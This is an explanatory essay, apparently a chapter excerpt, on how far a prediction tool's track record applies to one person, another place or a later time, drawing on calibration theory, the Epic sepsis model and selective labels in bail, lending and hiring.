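Imrey and Dawid therefore propose calling the 35% an "individualized" risk. Phrases such as "his risk" hide that the figure is the rate in a group chosen to resemble the man, and describes the group however closely its members resemble him.

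Some of the original criticism still holds. An interval of 27% to 44% is wide, even for a group. The nine VRAG categories amounted to only three distinct levels of risk when judged by whether their intervals overlapped. Imrey and Dawid found five levels in the same data by fitting a single curve through all nine categories, and more data would separate the categories further. They also accept that different tools may classify the same person differently, with no objective reason to prefer one tool, and that a tool may not work in a new community or a later decade. More data of the same kind would not solve either problem.

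The tools can still be useful. If courts required precise intervals for each individual's risk, they would also have to give up every other way of assessing risk, including psychiatrists' judgment. A tool can help prevent violence without being precise about any one person. If courts can distinguish groups with high and low rates of violence and treat them differently, fewer people will become victims and fewer harmless offenders will lose their freedom. That is a good reason for a court to use the tools when deciding how to handle thousands of cases, but the man in the fifth category still can't know whether he resembles the 41 who reoffended or the 75 who did not.

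### Testing individual predictions against groups

The reasoning so far has taken a group's frequency and applied it to one person. Dawid argues that this works only when we know nothing relevant that distinguishes the person from the rest of the group. If all we know about Karl is that he is a student, the failure rate among students is a sensible estimate of his chance of failing an exam. It stops being a sensible estimate once we learn that he is unusually bright. We nearly always know something of this sort about a real defendant or patient.

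Dawid's alternative goes from individuals to groups. A forecaster gives each person a probability by any method, and we then check whether the probabilities match what happened in groups we choose. The checks can become stricter. Suppose it rains every second day, on the odd-numbered days, and a weather forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain. Half of all days are wet, so the forecasts are right on average. They are also right at each level of prediction, since the only level is 50%. But if we check only odd-numbered days, the forecaster fails, because all of them are wet. The strictest check allows any group we can pick out with the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

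If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every check of this strictest kind, their predictions must become practically identical in the long run, without anyone choosing a reference class. This still doesn't give any single person a definite probability, because the result holds only for an endless series of predictions. One could change the probabilities of any finite number of people without failing a check. Also, no general forecasting method is sure to pass every check.

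The probabilities also depend on what the forecaster knows. A good forecaster who knows only age and sex might give everyone in a group a probability of 40%, while one who also knows about drug use might give 20% to some of them and 60% to others. Both could pass every check that their own information allows. Dawid concludes that there are no objective individual risks for a forecast to get right. One can still test a forecaster's predictions in many relevant groups and, if they pass, have "some limited confidence" in the next prediction.

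### Getting many groups right at once

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this idea to a limited amount of data. The developers list groups, which may overlap, and require the model to be calibrated in each of them rather than in every possible group. A model for the 400 men might have to be calibrated for men with jobs, men who use drugs and men with previous convictions at the same time.

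*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) describes the basic step for this. The developers look for a group in which the average prediction differs from the observed rate, and shift the predictions for everyone in that group by the difference. This may create a mismatch in an overlapping group, which then needs its own correction. The process must end, because every correction reduces the model's mean squared error, or Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. The amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of groups.

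A multicalibrated model gives the man one prediction, and its predictions are right on average for both employed men and drug users, so nobody has to choose which group's record applies to him. But several models can meet this standard and still disagree about him. If the list had contained only groups defined by age and sex, a model that also used employment could give him 20%, and one that also used drug use could give him 45%. Both would be perfectly calibrated among the 400 men of his age.

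### How two models can settle a disagreement

Roth and colleagues show that people with two such models can use a procedure called reconciliation to test a large disagreement between the models. The test is possible because the models can't both be right about the people on whom they disagree.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 10 percentage points, and find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than that.
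2. Divide these people into those for whom model A gives the higher number and those for whom model B does.
3. In each part, compare the observed rate with each model's average prediction. The two averages are more than 10 points apart, so at least one of them must be more than 5 points off.
4. Find the worst error, measured as the part's share of the population times the square of the gap. Shift that model's predictions for everyone in that part by the gap.
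5. Start again with the corrected model, and stop when the models differ by more than the tolerance for less than a chosen share of people, such as 5%.

Suppose two models agree about 800 of 1,000 people. For the other 200, model A predicts a 60% chance of the outcome and model B predicts 30%. Of those 200 people, 70, or 35%, have the outcome. That rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, which refutes A's 60% but not B's 30%. The procedure lowers A's predictions for these people by 25 points, to 35%. The models are now 5 points apart, which is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops.

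The correction also makes A more accurate. For a person with prediction f and outcome y (1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't), adding d to the prediction reduces the squared error by

(f − y)² − (f + d − y)² = 2d(y − f) − d²

The average of y − f over the group is the gap between the observed rate and the prediction, and the procedure sets d equal to that gap. The reduction for the group is therefore 2d² − d² = d². For the whole population, the reduction is d² times the group's share, or 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125 in this case. The reduction from correcting B instead would have been only 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005.

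In this procedure, the reference class is the group of people on whom the models disagree in the same way. The employment model gave the man 20% and the drug-use model gave him 45%. The drug-use model's number is much higher for exactly the 100 men who have a job and use drugs, a group that neither model had separated out. Of those men, 30% reoffended.

The same reasoning applies to the intensive care patients. The two models' predictions differed by more than 20 points for about 2,240 of them. One model must have given the higher number for at least half of these patients, or about 1,120. For that group, at least one model was off by more than 10 points on average. Both models were valid by the usual tests, as Stern said, but anyone with the records could have found out which one was wrong about these patients and improved it.

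### What the theorem guarantees

Roth and colleagues prove that reconciliation ends for any two models and any number of characteristics. Each correction reduces one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount, which depends on the tolerance and the chosen share, so the number of corrections is limited. When the corrections end, the two models' predictions differ by no more than the tolerance for almost everyone, and neither model is less accurate than it was at the start.

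These guarantees also hold, with a margin for sampling error, when the procedure uses a sample of people, as long as neither model learned from that sample. Closer agreement requires more data. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much, and halving the share of people on whom the models may still disagree takes about eight times as much.

Predictive multiplicity is still common in practice because developers usually look for the best model of one type, such as a short decision tree or a neural network of a certain design. Several models of that type may be equally good, and the better model that reconciliation produces may not be of that type. For example, after a few corrections, a points table that an officer can add up by hand would also have a list of exceptions.

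The theorem also suggests a way for outsiders to challenge a model. Roth and colleagues propose attaching to each model a set of data reserved for disputes. Anyone who thought the model was wrong could offer a rival, and testing both on the data would show which one to correct and where. One set could settle a very large number of challenges. A defendant probably couldn't build a rival model alone, but an organisation of defence lawyers might.

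Agreement between models is not evidence that they are right about individuals. Reconciliation makes models more accurate, but it stops when they agree, which may be long before they are as accurate as they could be. Two models that give everyone the base rate of 20% already agree, so there is nothing to reconcile, but a third model might be far better than either. Roth and colleagues also give a weather version of the 60% puzzle. Each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have picked the wet days at random before the beginning of time, and no one could tell which from records of past weather.

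### Kasey's case

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the models will agree about any particular person. Suppose that after reconciliation, two models' predictions are within 1 percentage point of each other for 99% of people, and Kasey is in the other 1%. If an institution is about to use one of them to make an important decision about Kasey, why should Kasey care that the models agree about nearly everyone else?

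Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. But they argue that few people are in Kasey's position, so an institution can treat them differently. It could send their cases to a panel of experts, which would be too expensive to do for everyone. Or, if Kasey would clearly prefer one result, it could use whichever prediction is more favourable.

Even for a tool used as often as OxRec, 1% would be only a few hundred cases a year, which a panel could perhaps review. Its review would help only if experts judge such cases better than the models do, which would need separate evidence. An insurer can easily use the favourable prediction, because it loses only a little money on a lower premium. A parole board that did the same would expose possible victims to a greater risk. For a patient deciding about surgery, neither prediction is the favourable one, because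 an estimate that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high.

The people on whom the models still disagree, like Kasey, may also have something in common. Roth and colleagues show that after reconciliation the models' average predictions for any group can differ by at most the tolerance plus the leftover share divided by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 1 point and a leftover share of 1%, the limit is 6 points for a group that makes up a fifth of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 101 points, which rules nothing out because predictions can't differ by more than 100. The models could therefore still disagree about every member of a minority that small. The 99% also refers only to the population that the sample represents, so if the sample leaves some people out, the models may disagree about many more people than that figure suggests.

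### Does calibration have a reference class problem of its own?

Dawid's checks, multicalibration and reconciliation all test predictions against outcomes in groups, so someone has to choose the groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this brings the reference class problem back. She criticises the common claim that if a risk score is calibrated separately for black and white defendants, a given score "means the same thing" whichever group a defendant belongs to. A defendant also belongs to groups defined by age, sex, neighbourhood and much else, and the score may be badly calibrated in some of them. Saying what the score means for this defendant therefore requires a reason to put race ahead of the other groups, and Hu finds that defenders of the claim don't give one.

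Requiring calibration in every group doesn't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other model, one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the tool gave 200 people a 50% risk, and 100 of them did not have the outcome. Those 100 are a group with a predicted rate of 50% and an observed rate of zero.

That last argument is weaker than it seems, because nobody could have identified those 100 people beforehand. Dawid's checks exclude such groups, since they use only groups that can be picked out without knowing the outcomes. But Hu's main point doesn't depend on such groups. Even ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and no ordinary validation study has enough people to check them all.

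Höltgen replies that "the reference class problem is not actually a problem." On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a way of describing a situation and a way of turning the description into a number. Different methods give different numbers, and none of them is the true one. A method is useful if it is calibrated on the sets of cases the user cares about, so the user should choose those sets and pick a method that can be expected to be calibrated on them. Höltgen's example is a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. To predict how well this policy will work overall, the person needs forecasts that are right on average for the days above 25% and for the days below it, but the forecasts don't also have to be right on average for other sets of days, such as Tuesdays.

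Höltgen applies this to the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. The figure apparently came from the website of a genetic testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Dawid had asked whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, as long as she understood that another method could have given a different number.

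This is a good answer for an institution that makes thousands of similar decisions and can say which totals it needs to get right, but it is less helpful to the person the decision is about. Jolie had one decision to make about breast cancer, and Höltgen concedes that we can't expect predictions to be calibrated over just a few grave choices. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason to rely on the next prediction, but it may be sensible to be more cautious than the percentage alone suggests.

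When the institution and the person are on opposite sides, as in a parole hearing, they may also disagree about which groups matter. Dawid suggests legislators could settle this by listing the characteristics a risk assessment should consider. A short list would make the predictions less personal but easier to test. Someone could still appeal on the ground that the list left out a relevant fact about them, but they would have to show why it mattered.

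## Does a record carry over to another place or time?

Even if the probation service and the man's lawyer agree on which characteristics matter, the rates they look up will describe people from earlier years, and often from somewhere else. OxRec's weights, for instance, were derived from data on Swedish prisoners. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a difference between the people or conditions a model was tested on and those it is used on.

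The mix of people may change, as when a prison starts to take in younger men. The base rate may change, so that the outcome becomes more or less common. Or the relation between characteristics and outcome may change, so that people with the same recorded characteristics as before now have a different risk. These changes often happen together, but they make predictions worse in different ways.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

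Suppose the tool that scored 1,000 people is used in a town where 10% of people have the outcome instead of 20%. It still flags half of the people with the outcome and 12.5% of the people without it.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | 100 | about 113 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 31% |
| Outcome rate among unflagged people | 12.5% | 6% |
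| AUC | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The tool has become no worse at telling people apart, yet most of its flags are now false alarms. AUC stays the same because it compares people who have the outcome with people who don't, however many there are of each. The positive predictive value depends on the base rate through a short formula:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

For this tool the ratio is 0.5/0.125, or 4. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or 50%. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9, or 31%.

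Base rates differ this much between real hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialised cancer centres, 26% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 10% at the other centres. The example's assumption that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay fixed was only roughly true in this study, where the models had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

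### When the people or the pattern change

A change in the mix of people can lower AUC even if the model estimates every person's risk correctly. The more alike people are, the closer their risks are and the harder it is to rank them. An external test of 104 models for heart disease, which Van Calster and colleagues also cite, found a median AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 in the data used to build the models. Adjusting for differences between the original and new patients raised the median to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore came from testing the models on people who resembled one another more.

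The mix of people can also differ in ways the tool doesn't record. Its 50% prediction may, as before, average 100 people with an 80% risk and 100 with a 20% risk. If another town has 40 of the first kind and 160 of the second, 64 of the 200 will have the outcome, or 32%. The risk for each kind of person is the same in both towns, but anyone who sees only the recorded characteristics will conclude that the same sort of people are at lower risk in the second.

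Sometimes the pattern a model learned reverses. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe models that used chemical marks on DNA to predict which patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, would respond to each of three drugs. In the patients used to build them, the models had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.89. In a separate group from Oxford, two of them fell to 0.75 and the third to 0.25. An AUC of 0.25 is worse than chance, which is 0.5. It means that when a patient who responded to the drug was compared with one who didn't, the one who responded had the lower score in three pairs out of four.

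### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's percentages to fit local outcomes without changing the order in which it ranks people. In its simplest form, it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. When the base rate falls from 20% to 10%, the odds before any flag fall from 1/4 to 1/9, so the multiplier is 4/9. This changes the tool's 50% estimate to 31% and its 12.5% estimate to 6%, which match the rates in the new town. The correction may also change what an institution should do. For example, a court that acts only on risks above 40% should stop acting on this tool's flags, because flagged people now have a 31% risk.

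Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number doesn't always correct a model. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting death after a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients from the western United States and tested on 38,642 others from the same trial. It predicted the total number of deaths almost perfectly, but its calibration slope was 0.72 and its predictions above 20% were too high. Lowering everyone's odds would have made the predicted total too low. The model needed a second correction that pulls extreme predictions towards the average. It was built on data with only 135 deaths, which is probably part of the reason its predictions were too extreme.

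Neither correction can restore a lost ability to separate people with different chances of the outcome. If flagged and unflagged people in the new town both have the outcome 20% of the time, recalibration correctly gives everyone 20%, but the tool is useless because everyone gets the same prediction. In the town with 40 people at 80% and 160 at 20%, recalibration can replace the 50% with 32%, but separating the two groups takes new information about the people in them, and usually a new model.

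### Can anyone call a model validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should assume a model's record will carry over to another place or time, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

The least obvious of these differences is in how people are measured. Researchers trained a neural network to detect fractures on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it had an AUC of 0.78 on images set aside from the same collection. When they compared patients with and without fractures matched on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched the type of scanner, the urgency of the order and other details of how the hospital handled the case. The network seems to have learned largely which patients got which scan, so most of its record would be irrelevant at a hospital that uses one machine for everyone.

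Measurements also depend on human judgment. Forty clinicians who examined women with ovarian tumours recorded anywhere from roughly 0% to 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy, partly because some asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted. A model built on careless blood pressure readings will give blood pressure too little weight for a clinic that measures it carefully, so better measurement doesn't necessarily help.

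Van Calster and colleagues say that even good results in tens of varied places would not guarantee good results in the next one. Taken alone, that is a weak objection, since no amount of evidence guarantees anything about a new case. But tests in many places do something a single test can't, which is to show how much performance varies from place to place. From that, statisticians calculate a prediction interval for the next place, roughly

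average ± 2 × √(variance between places + variance of the estimated average)

Testing more patients shrinks only the second term. One covid-19 model was tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths had a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore expect the model to rank its patients better than chance, but the actual number of deaths could be anywhere from about a quarter of the number predicted to nearly twice that number.

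The opposing view, which Collins and colleagues accept, is that a large, representative development sample can make an immediate external test unnecessary. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Van Calster co-wrote both papers, and both criticise journals that refuse to publish a new model without an external test, because the rule encourages researchers to find one convenient dataset where the model does well. The exception also applies only to a model used now, on the population that supplied its data, such as a national model used in the same country. It doesn't cover use in a hospital abroad or in the same hospital in ten years.

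Whether a record carries over depends on the distance between the test and the intended use, which Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, call the validation gap. A further test in a third place adds little if the gap is small, and may not narrow it if it is large. Researchers often don't make clear how large the gap is. Alpers and Westphal examined 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external test, and only 56% specified what kind of carry-over the test was meant to establish. Many models have no external test at all. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on predicting lung problems around surgery and found that nine had tested a model at another institution.

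### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, whose software stores the medical records of many American hospitals, sells a model that alerts staff to patients who are likely to develop sepsis. Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

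In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Judged by sample size alone, Epic's record had looked far stronger than any Michigan could produce.

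Part of the disagreement was about what the model predicted. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and the Michigan team from clinical signs, and the researcher considered billing codes too imprecise to matter to patients. So the original record may have been accurate about an outcome that doctors had little use for.

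The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A reliable warning would be especially useful at those hospitals.

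Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different type of model, predicts sepsis as clinically defined, and is trained on each hospital's own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, right after each one switched to it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

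| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The AUCs Epic reported for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were also accurate this time.

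The results still don't transfer from one hospital to the next. A score of 30 is far above the threshold in Michigan and well below it in Atlanta, so no hospital could have copied another's threshold. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a flag there was less likely to be right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the same accuracy, about half of its flags would have been right.

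Two features of the study limit what a new customer can conclude from it. The researchers left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system, because Epic advises against using the model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. All four systems had also already adapted the model to their own patients, so the study did not test the model as Epic ships it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

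### Models tested on trials and countries they had not seen

Chekroud and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, used data from several independent clinical trials to build models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would do on antipsychotic drugs. The models were highly accurate within the trial that supplied their data but did no better than chance when applied to another trial. The researchers also built models on pooled data from all the trials but one, and these did not predict outcomes in the remaining trial any better.

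Pooling the trials gave the models more patients to learn from, so it should have improved their predictions if they had merely fitted chance patterns in small samples. It seems more likely that what predicted improvement in one trial depended on who had enrolled and how the investigators ran it. The British covid-19 model passed the same kind of test in every region left out, but those were regions of one country during one epidemic. It also predicted whether patients would deteriorate, which is probably easier to record consistently than improvement in schizophrenia. The schizophrenia result shows that even high accuracy within one trial can be no guide to accuracy outside it, though it does not prove that models generally fail elsewhere.

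A model for patients with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, did much better. *Enhancement of Inpatient Mortality Prognostication With Machine Learning* (2025) used admission data from 7,239 patients at 115 centres around the world to predict who would die in hospital. The best model had an AUC of 0.815 overall, ranging from 0.768 in the poorest group of countries to 0.867 in upper-middle-income countries. Its AUC was 0.859 on 28,670 American veterans whose data had not been used to build it.

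That is unusually broad evidence that the model can rank patients. Its percentages may not carry over, though, because 4% of the veterans died in hospital, against 11% of the original patients. If the base rate were the only difference, a predicted 20% would have meant a true risk of about 8%. But the veterans' livers were also in better condition on admission, and the model would have accounted for some of that, so the real error could be much smaller. Only a calibration check can show how large it is. Also, 96% of the veterans were men, and Baydili and colleagues note that the result doesn't show how accurate the percentages are for women and younger patients.

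A system can also have a good overall figure and still fail the patients who matter most. Baydili and colleagues report that a pancreatic cancer detector had AUCs above 0.99 in two Taiwanese test sets and 0.92 in an American one, but its sensitivity for tumours under 2 centimetres fell from 92% to 63%. Doctors are most likely to miss small tumours, so this is where they would want the software.

### How models go out of date

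As time passes, the conditions in which a model is used change, much as they would if it were moved to another hospital, but without anyone deciding to change them. The gradual loss of accuracy that results is called drift.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, became less accurate over time. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, almost three times the 2.8% who died. The predictions rose because surgeons were operating on older patients and on more people who had recently had a heart attack. Deaths fell anyway, probably because surgery and aftercare had improved.

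This did not show up in the AUC, which stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, because the kinds of patients at highest risk in 2001 were still, broadly, those at highest risk in 2011. Models of sudden kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals showed the same pattern. Researchers built several types of model on patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. AUC stayed near 0.75 throughout, but every type, from simple regressions to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk.

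A model that ranks people's risks well may not keep doing so. Lee and colleagues describe two models for predicting lung complications after surgery that performed substantially worse on later patients from the same institutions. People can also change how they respond to a system. Baydili and colleagues cite a trial of software that highlights growths during colonoscopy. Doctors using the software found more growths than doctors without it in the first half of the study, but the advantage was no longer statistically detectable in the second half. In a later analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies, the software helped in the first three procedures of the day but not afterwards. The researchers suspected that doctors had stopped responding to repeated prompts, so the software's accuracy may not have changed.

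Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From bedside to bench* that external tests have to be repeated for as long as a tool is in use. An estimated 10,000 new medical prediction models are published every year, so most will never get this repeated testing.

### When the vendor changes the system

A track record belongs to the version of a system that made the predictions. When a vendor retrains the model, the product may keep its name even though a different version now makes the predictions.

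Alpers and Westphal distinguish the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a procedure for building models. If a hospital builds a model on patients from 1990 to 2000 and never updates it, the model is fixed and its data get older every year. A hospital that instead rebuilds its model every year from the latest ten years of patients is following a procedure. If the last eight yearly models all did well in the year after they were built, that is good evidence that the ninth will too, even though it has no record of its own. This holds only if the procedure stayed the same.

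The second Epic model is best understood as a set of related models produced by the same procedure. Each of the four health systems tested a different one, and a fifth hospital will get another. That hospital has some reason to expect an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, but the earlier results give it no threshold or percentage that it can use. The first version's record is almost no evidence of how the second will perform, because Epic changed the type of model, the outcome and the source of the data.

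For smaller changes, an evaluator can run both versions on the same people to work out how much of the old record still applies. Suppose the old and new versions of the 1,000-person tool agree about 950 people, and the new version drops 25 of the old flags and adds 25 others. In the worst case, all 25 dropped people have the outcome and none of the 25 added people do, so the positive predictive value falls from 50% to 37.5%. In the best case, it rises to 62.5%. Disagreement about 5% of people is therefore enough to make the old figure unreliable. If the versions had disagreed about only two people, the value could not have moved by more than half a percentage point. The evaluator can calculate these limits without waiting for any outcomes, and then needs the outcomes of only the 50 people on whom the versions differ to find out which version is better.

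Replacing a language model is usually a large change. If a résumé ranker sends each application to a language model and the vendor switches to a newer one, every score may shift, even for identical applications. The newer model may well be more capable in general, which is a reason to expect good results from a new test. The test is still necessary, because general ability doesn't determine where scores fall relative to a threshold chosen for the old model.

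Slow outcomes make it harder for each version of a tool to build its own record. If a tool predicts reoffending within two years, nobody can check its first prediction until two years have passed. A vendor that replaces the underlying model every six months will retire each version before it has a record. The vendor can test each new version on old cases with known outcomes, but this works only if the case files haven't changed since the decision and neither the cases nor their outcomes were in the new model's training data.

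Regulators have begun to allow for such changes. As Baydili and colleagues describe, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical software file a plan that lists the changes they intend to make and how they will test each one.

### Testing on site

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before a hospital uses any model. The safest form is a silent test, in which the software scores current patients, staff don't see the scores, and researchers later compare them with what happened. This can reveal a different base rate, a threshold that doesn't suit the hospital, percentages that are too high or too low, and faults in the data supply, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the model to use.

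Collecting enough local cases to test a system is quick when the outcome is common. The University of Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in the four months of the Epic study, so it would have reached 100 cases in about nine days and 400 in about five weeks. A probation service testing a two-year prediction would need more than two years.

A silent test can't show what happens once staff see the scores, act on them and perhaps prevent the outcome. A silent test is also hard to arrange when an older system is already running. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead, the new version went live and the old one ran in the background.

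After the launch, the number of alerts is the fastest thing to monitor. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first Epic model around the arrival of covid-19. Within weeks of the first case, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients had fallen by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off. The count showed at once that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and more of the alerts may have been justified.

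Detecting a loss of accuracy requires enough outcomes. A hospital that performed 1,000 heart operations at the end of the EuroSCORE study would have expected 76 deaths and seen about 28. Chance would rarely move the count by more than 17, so the error would have been obvious. At the start of the study, the hospital would have expected 56 deaths and seen 41, a gap only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. A hospital with 100 operations a year would have needed a decade to notice the error, and by then the error had grown.

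Regular recalibration can correct for this kind of drift. Collins and colleagues describe a version that estimates the weight of each characteristic from all available years but takes the overall level of risk from the most recent ones. Recalibration always lags somewhat behind changes in risk, and it needs enough recent outcomes. After 1,000 operations and 28 deaths, the death rate is uncertain by about 1 percentage point either way. A small hospital that recalibrated every year on two or three deaths would mostly be adjusting its model to chance variation, and would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

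## Which outcomes does a record leave out?

A hospital that checks its heart surgery model can find out which of its surgical patients died, whatever the model predicted. Employers, lenders and courts rarely have a record this complete, because their own decisions determine whose outcomes they see.

Suppose an employer uses the tool from the 1,000-person example to screen for applicants who will do well in the job. The tool advances 200 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 100 do well. Another 100 of the 800 rejected applicants would have done well, but they work elsewhere and the employer never hears about them, so it can fill in only the top row of the table.

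The top row alone gives the positive predictive value, which is 50%. Sensitivity, the base rate and AUC also depend on the rejected applicants, so very different tools could have produced the employer's record.

| Good applicants among the 800 rejected | Positive predictive value | Share of good applicants advanced | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 400 | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |

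In the last row, the tool does no better than picking at random. The employer could see a steady 50% for years while the number of good people it turned away rose from 100 to 400.

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that are recorded only when an earlier decision made them possible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail and bank loans as examples. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a defendant in jail cannot miss a trial or commit an offence in the community. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in laboratory testing, child welfare and financial auditing.

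Bail records leave out false positives, whereas hiring records leave out false negatives. If a judge detains the 200 flagged defendants and releases the other 800, the court will learn that 100 of the released people reoffended, but not that 100 of the detained people would not have. Similarly, an employer sees its bad hires but not the good applicants it rejected. Because they see only one kind of mistake, employers may become too reluctant to hire and courts too reluctant to release.

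Retraining a model on such a record can entrench the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a toy case in which a decision-maker accepts only one type of person, and everyone accepted has the same outcome. Retraining on those people alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because the data contains no cases that count against it.

### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

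The easiest remedy is to assume that rejected people would have done as well as accepted people with the same recorded characteristics. This fails if the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the file, such as a poor interview, or if the institution never accepted anyone similar. An employer that has never hired a person without a degree has no outcomes from which to estimate how such people would do. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often don't work in such cases, even if the file contains everything relevant.

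One proposal is for developers to fill in missing outcomes using cases on which experts consistently agree. If every recruiter would reject an applicant, the developers record that applicant as a failure, although nobody saw the applicant fail. This is sensible where the experts are good judges, but if all the recruiters share a prejudice, the developers will record failures for applicants who might have done well.

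Lenders have long estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir, 2024) tested a new version on data from a randomised trial that represented all would-be borrowers, including those a lender would normally refuse, and found that it improved scoring models only modestly. Correcting how lenders evaluate their models was much more promising, which suggests that having outcomes only for accepted applicants distorts a model's track record more than it harms the model itself.

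Differences between decision-makers provide better evidence. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines bail decisions, where some judges release many more defendants than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them reoffend. An algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the 900, and the records show that 50 of those reoffended. If the court had detained those 100 too, it would have released 800 people, of whom 90 reoffended. A strict judge released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 110 reoffended. Using the algorithm to choose the additional detentions would therefore have matched the strict judge's release rate with 20 fewer reoffenders.

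This method, called contraction, doesn't require guessing unseen outcomes, but it works only if the court assigns cases more or less at random, so that the two judges see similar defendants. It can test only rules stricter than the lenient judge, and it provides no information about the 100 people whom even that judge detained. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and uses differences between decision-makers more formally, including to calculate bounds (the highest and lowest values the data allow).

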